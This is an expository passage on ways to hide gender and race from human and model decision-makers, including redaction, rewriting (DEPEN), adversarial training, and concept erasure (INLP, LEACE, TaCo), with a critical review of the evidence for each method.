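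A well-known precedent for masking gender from human readers is the orchestra audition held behind a curtain, which De-Arteaga and colleagues mention considerably improved orchestras' gender diversity. Because listeners can still hear a candidate's shoes, orchestras also commonly lay a carpet or ask candidates to take their shoes off. Implicit cues in a text can also reveal gender, but a human reader may not notice them or know what they indicate. Whether readers can use these cues needs testing for each kind of text. In the study of stereotyped Singaporean résumés, people inferred gender almost as well as the language model did.

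Race-blind charging applies the same idea to criminal justice. Software removes names, racial descriptions and other details that could reveal race, such as hair colour and locations, from a police report before a prosecutor reads it and decides whether to charge the suspect. *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues, 2021) introduced such a system at a large American district attorney's office. Human reviewers found it difficult to guess a suspect's race from the redacted reports. Charging rates hardly changed, but the researchers had already found little evidence of racial bias in that office's charging decisions. The trial shows that the method is practical, but not how much it would help in an office with serious bias.

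Since 2025, California has required prosecutors to make an initial decision from redacted material for many cases, then review the complete file and document their reasons if they change the decision.

A trained model could perhaps still infer race from the redacted reports, but this does no harm if no model takes part in the decision. It would matter if the office trained software to recommend charges, using redacted reports and past decisions, because that would recreate the conditions of the nursing-note simulation. Redaction also cannot correct bias that arose before the prosecutor opened the file. If officers stop Black suspects more readily, or describe the same behaviour more harshly when the suspect is Black, that bias remains in the report the prosecutor reads.

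### Rewriting the text

Rewriting systems replace gendered wording with fluent alternatives, which avoids visible gaps. He and colleagues built one called DEPEN and tested it on reference letters for applicants to a computer science graduate programme. It works in two stages:

1. A BERT gender classifier picks out the most telling tokens in a sentence, and DEPEN masks them.
2. A text-generating model, BART, fills the gaps. While it writes, DEPEN repeatedly adjusts its internal vectors to make a gender classifier as uncertain as possible.

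If the classifier gives the new sentence a probability $p$ of "female", the quantity to minimise is

$$-\tfrac12\log p-\tfrac12\log(1-p)$$

This is 1.20 at $p=0.9$ and reaches its minimum of 0.69 at $p=0.5$. In one sentence, "this lovely girl really popular in classroom" became "this young student really shine in classroom".

Rewriting letters with DEPEN lowered the gender classifier's accuracy from 92% to 52%, while a system that followed simple replacement rules lowered it to 74%. But He and colleagues don't report training a new classifier on the rewritten letters. DEPEN chooses wording that makes gender hard for a classifier to predict, so low accuracy from an existing classifier is weak evidence that the signal is gone. A new classifier might learn to recognise the replacements DEPEN uses most often.

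The evidence that the letters kept their meaning is also limited. A model predicted admission decisions from the sentences with 63.2% accuracy before rewriting and 63.0% afterwards. But when another version of the system turned the letters into near-nonsense, the model still reached 58.7%. Since accuracy fell so little even then, a nearly unchanged score does not prove that the useful content survived. He and colleagues warn that rewriting may remove meaningful information or subtly change a sentence's meaning, and suggest that someone such as the letter's author should check the result.

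Tokpo and Calders used LIME to choose which words to mask, and combined the masked text with a vector summarising the original's content. A separate classifier judged 88% of the gender-biased comments to be neutral after rewriting. Disguising the author's gender was harder. When the system rewrote restaurant reviews by women to look like reviews by men, the classifier labelled 43% of them male, compared with 18% of the originals.

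Such scores can be misleading. In one of their test versions, which lacked the content vector, 84% of the reviews passed as male because the system had learned to replace feminine words with "pistol" almost every time. Neither study tested how a model trained on the rewritten texts treats men and women in a later decision, so there is no direct evidence that rewriting makes decisions fairer.

### Adversarial training

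Adversarial training leaves the text alone and tries to teach the encoder to drop gender. A second network, the adversary, learns to predict gender from the encoder's vectors. The encoder learns to do its main task while making the adversary fail:

$$\min_{\text{encoder, task layer}}\ \max_{\text{adversary}}\ \big(L_{\text{task}}-\lambda L_{\text{adversary}}\big)$$

Each $L$ is a prediction loss, and $\lambda$ sets how much the encoder sacrifices on its task to mislead the adversary.

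Elazar and Goldberg (2018) showed in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* that adversarial training can appear to remove demographic information when it hasn't. They trained encoders on tweets, using adversaries to remove information about the author's gender, age or race. During training, the adversary's accuracy fell to chance. But a new classifier trained on the frozen encoder's vectors predicted the attribute substantially better than chance. Making the adversary stronger helped, but they still advised against relying on the method to remove demographic information.

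The encoder is trained against only one adversary, which is still adjusting as the encoder changes. The encoder can therefore store gender in a form that this adversary hasn't learned to detect. A new classifier can learn to detect it more easily because the finished encoder no longer changes. Testing an existing gender classifier on masked text differs from training a new one on that text in the same way. In He and colleagues' comparison, an adversarially trained rewriting system made even less difference, and gender accuracy stayed at 92%.

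### Erasing gender from the vectors

Concept erasure edits a trained model's vectors directly. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced an early method called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. It trains a linear classifier to predict gender, removes the direction that the classifier uses from every vector, and repeats the process on the resulting vectors until linear classifiers can't predict gender better than chance.

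Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, found a way to do this in one step, with a guarantee. For two genders, it is enough to make the average vector of women equal to the average vector of men. LEACE edits a vector $h$ as follows:

$$h'=h-W^{+}P\,W(h-\bar h)$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average of all the vectors. $W$ rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction, $P$ picks out the component along the difference between the two genders' averages, and $W^{+}$ reverses the rescaling. This is the smallest edit, on average, that makes the two averages equal.

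The guarantee follows from a short argument. A linear gender classifier computes a score $w\cdot h+b$, and its usual training losses are convex functions $\ell_g$ of that score, where $g$ is the recorded gender. For a convex function, the average loss is never lower than the loss at the average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_g(w\cdot h'+b)\mid g\big]\ \ge\ \ell_g(w\cdot\bar h+b)$$

Since both genders now have the same average vector $\bar h$, the right-hand side is the loss of a classifier that gives everyone the same score. No linear classifier can have a lower loss, however much data it has, provided the averages are equal in the data where it is used.

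Other classifiers can still find gender, however. Suppose that after erasure one number in the vector is always 0 for men, while for women it is 1 half the time and −1 otherwise. Both averages are 0, so logistic regression learns nothing from it. A classifier that squares the number is right every time, and a small neural network can learn to do much the same. (A cut-off at 0.5 would also be right 75% of the time. The guarantee covers the training loss, not the accuracy of every possible cut-off.)

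In *TaCo*, Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues (2023) applied several erasure methods to the vectors of occupation classifiers trained on Bias in Bios. LEACE and a related linear method hid gender well from logistic regression, but a network with one hidden layer could still recover it.

Their own method, TaCo, reduces the vectors to 20 components, called concepts. It estimates how much each concept matters for predicting gender and occupation, then removes those that matter most for gender relative to occupation. In RoBERTa, one concept had an importance of 32% for gender and 5% for occupation, and reflected words such as "she" and "his". Removing concepts like this made gender considerably harder for the neural network to predict, with little loss of accuracy on occupations. Jourdan and colleagues rightly argue that no model can recover the information in the deleted concepts, but the remaining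 concepts may contain gender information too, so the measured scores are better evidence than this argument.

In the unbalanced biographies, occupation alone predicts gender with 62% accuracy, so no erasure method can lower gender prediction below that level if the vectors still identify everyone's occupation perfectly.

### Does erasure make decisions fair?

Even perfect erasure of gender from the vectors would achieve only one kind of fairness, in which the classifier predicts each occupation at the same rate for women and men. Suppose 100 of 1,000 women and 10 of 1,000 men are nurses, and the classifier labels 55 people of each gender as nurses. If it recognises all 10 male nurses, it still recognises at most 55 of the 100 female nurses, so the gap in recognition rates, which De-Arteaga and colleagues measured, is at least 45 points. The classifier could close that gap only by missing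 at least half of the male nurses. Someone who wants equal recognition of women and men within each occupation should instead balance or reweight the data within occupations, and then measure the gaps.

Erasure is most promising where gender or race affects a model's answer but should not. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested language models on hiring decisions. When they added realistic details such as a description of the company, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points between demographic groups, favouring Black over White and female over male candidates. Instructing the models to avoid bias did not reliably remove the difference. In the open models, they found the directions associated with race and gender in the models' internal vectors, and set each vector's component along those directions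 to a neutral value. This usually reduced the difference to under 1 point and always to below 2.5 points, and the models otherwise worked about as well as before.

Removing a direction can change decisions in this way even if gender remains readable elsewhere, because it only has to disrupt the information the model was using. A company that shares its vectors faces a harder problem, since recipients can train any classifier on them. The hospital-note experiment with Llama 3.1 showed that making gender harder to read from one vector can leave it almost perfectly readable from another. The company therefore has to test the exact vectors it releases, using both linear and nonlinear classifiers.

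Erasure can also test whether a model uses gender at all. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) used INLP to remove properties such as part of speech from BERT's vectors and measured how much its predictions changed. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. A probe's accuracy on a property did not predict how much removing that property changed BERT's predictions. The equivalent test for an occupation classifier would check whether erasing gender changes more predictions than random removal does. Finding no difference would not prove that the classifier ignores gender, because its later layers might still use gender information that a linear method left behind.

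### Removal can hide relevant experience

A common objection to masking and erasure is that they also remove qualifications. The word "midwife", for example, predicts that a nurse is a woman, but a clinic hiring a midwife needs to see that word. In the résumé study, the screening model became useless once enough words were masked to hide gender almost completely.

Erasure has the same problem. In TaCo, one of RoBERTa's concepts mattered about equally for gender (16%) and occupation (12%), because it reflected professions dominated by one gender, such as dietitian and software engineer. Jourdan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't always separate gender from occupation.

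Masking can hide evidence of unfairness. If nurses overlook bruising on darker skin, the notes will mention it less often for Black patients. Deleting "bruising" from everyone's notes would make race harder to infer, but it would also remove a symptom that matters for treatment and make the missed care harder to discover.

The objection is weak for words like "husband", which have no bearing on job performance, but strong for words that describe the work itself. Reweighting avoids having to choose which words to mask. It leaves the text intact and weights the training examples so that gender no longer helps the classifier fit them. But it can't help when the reader is a person, and it requires gender labels for the training data.
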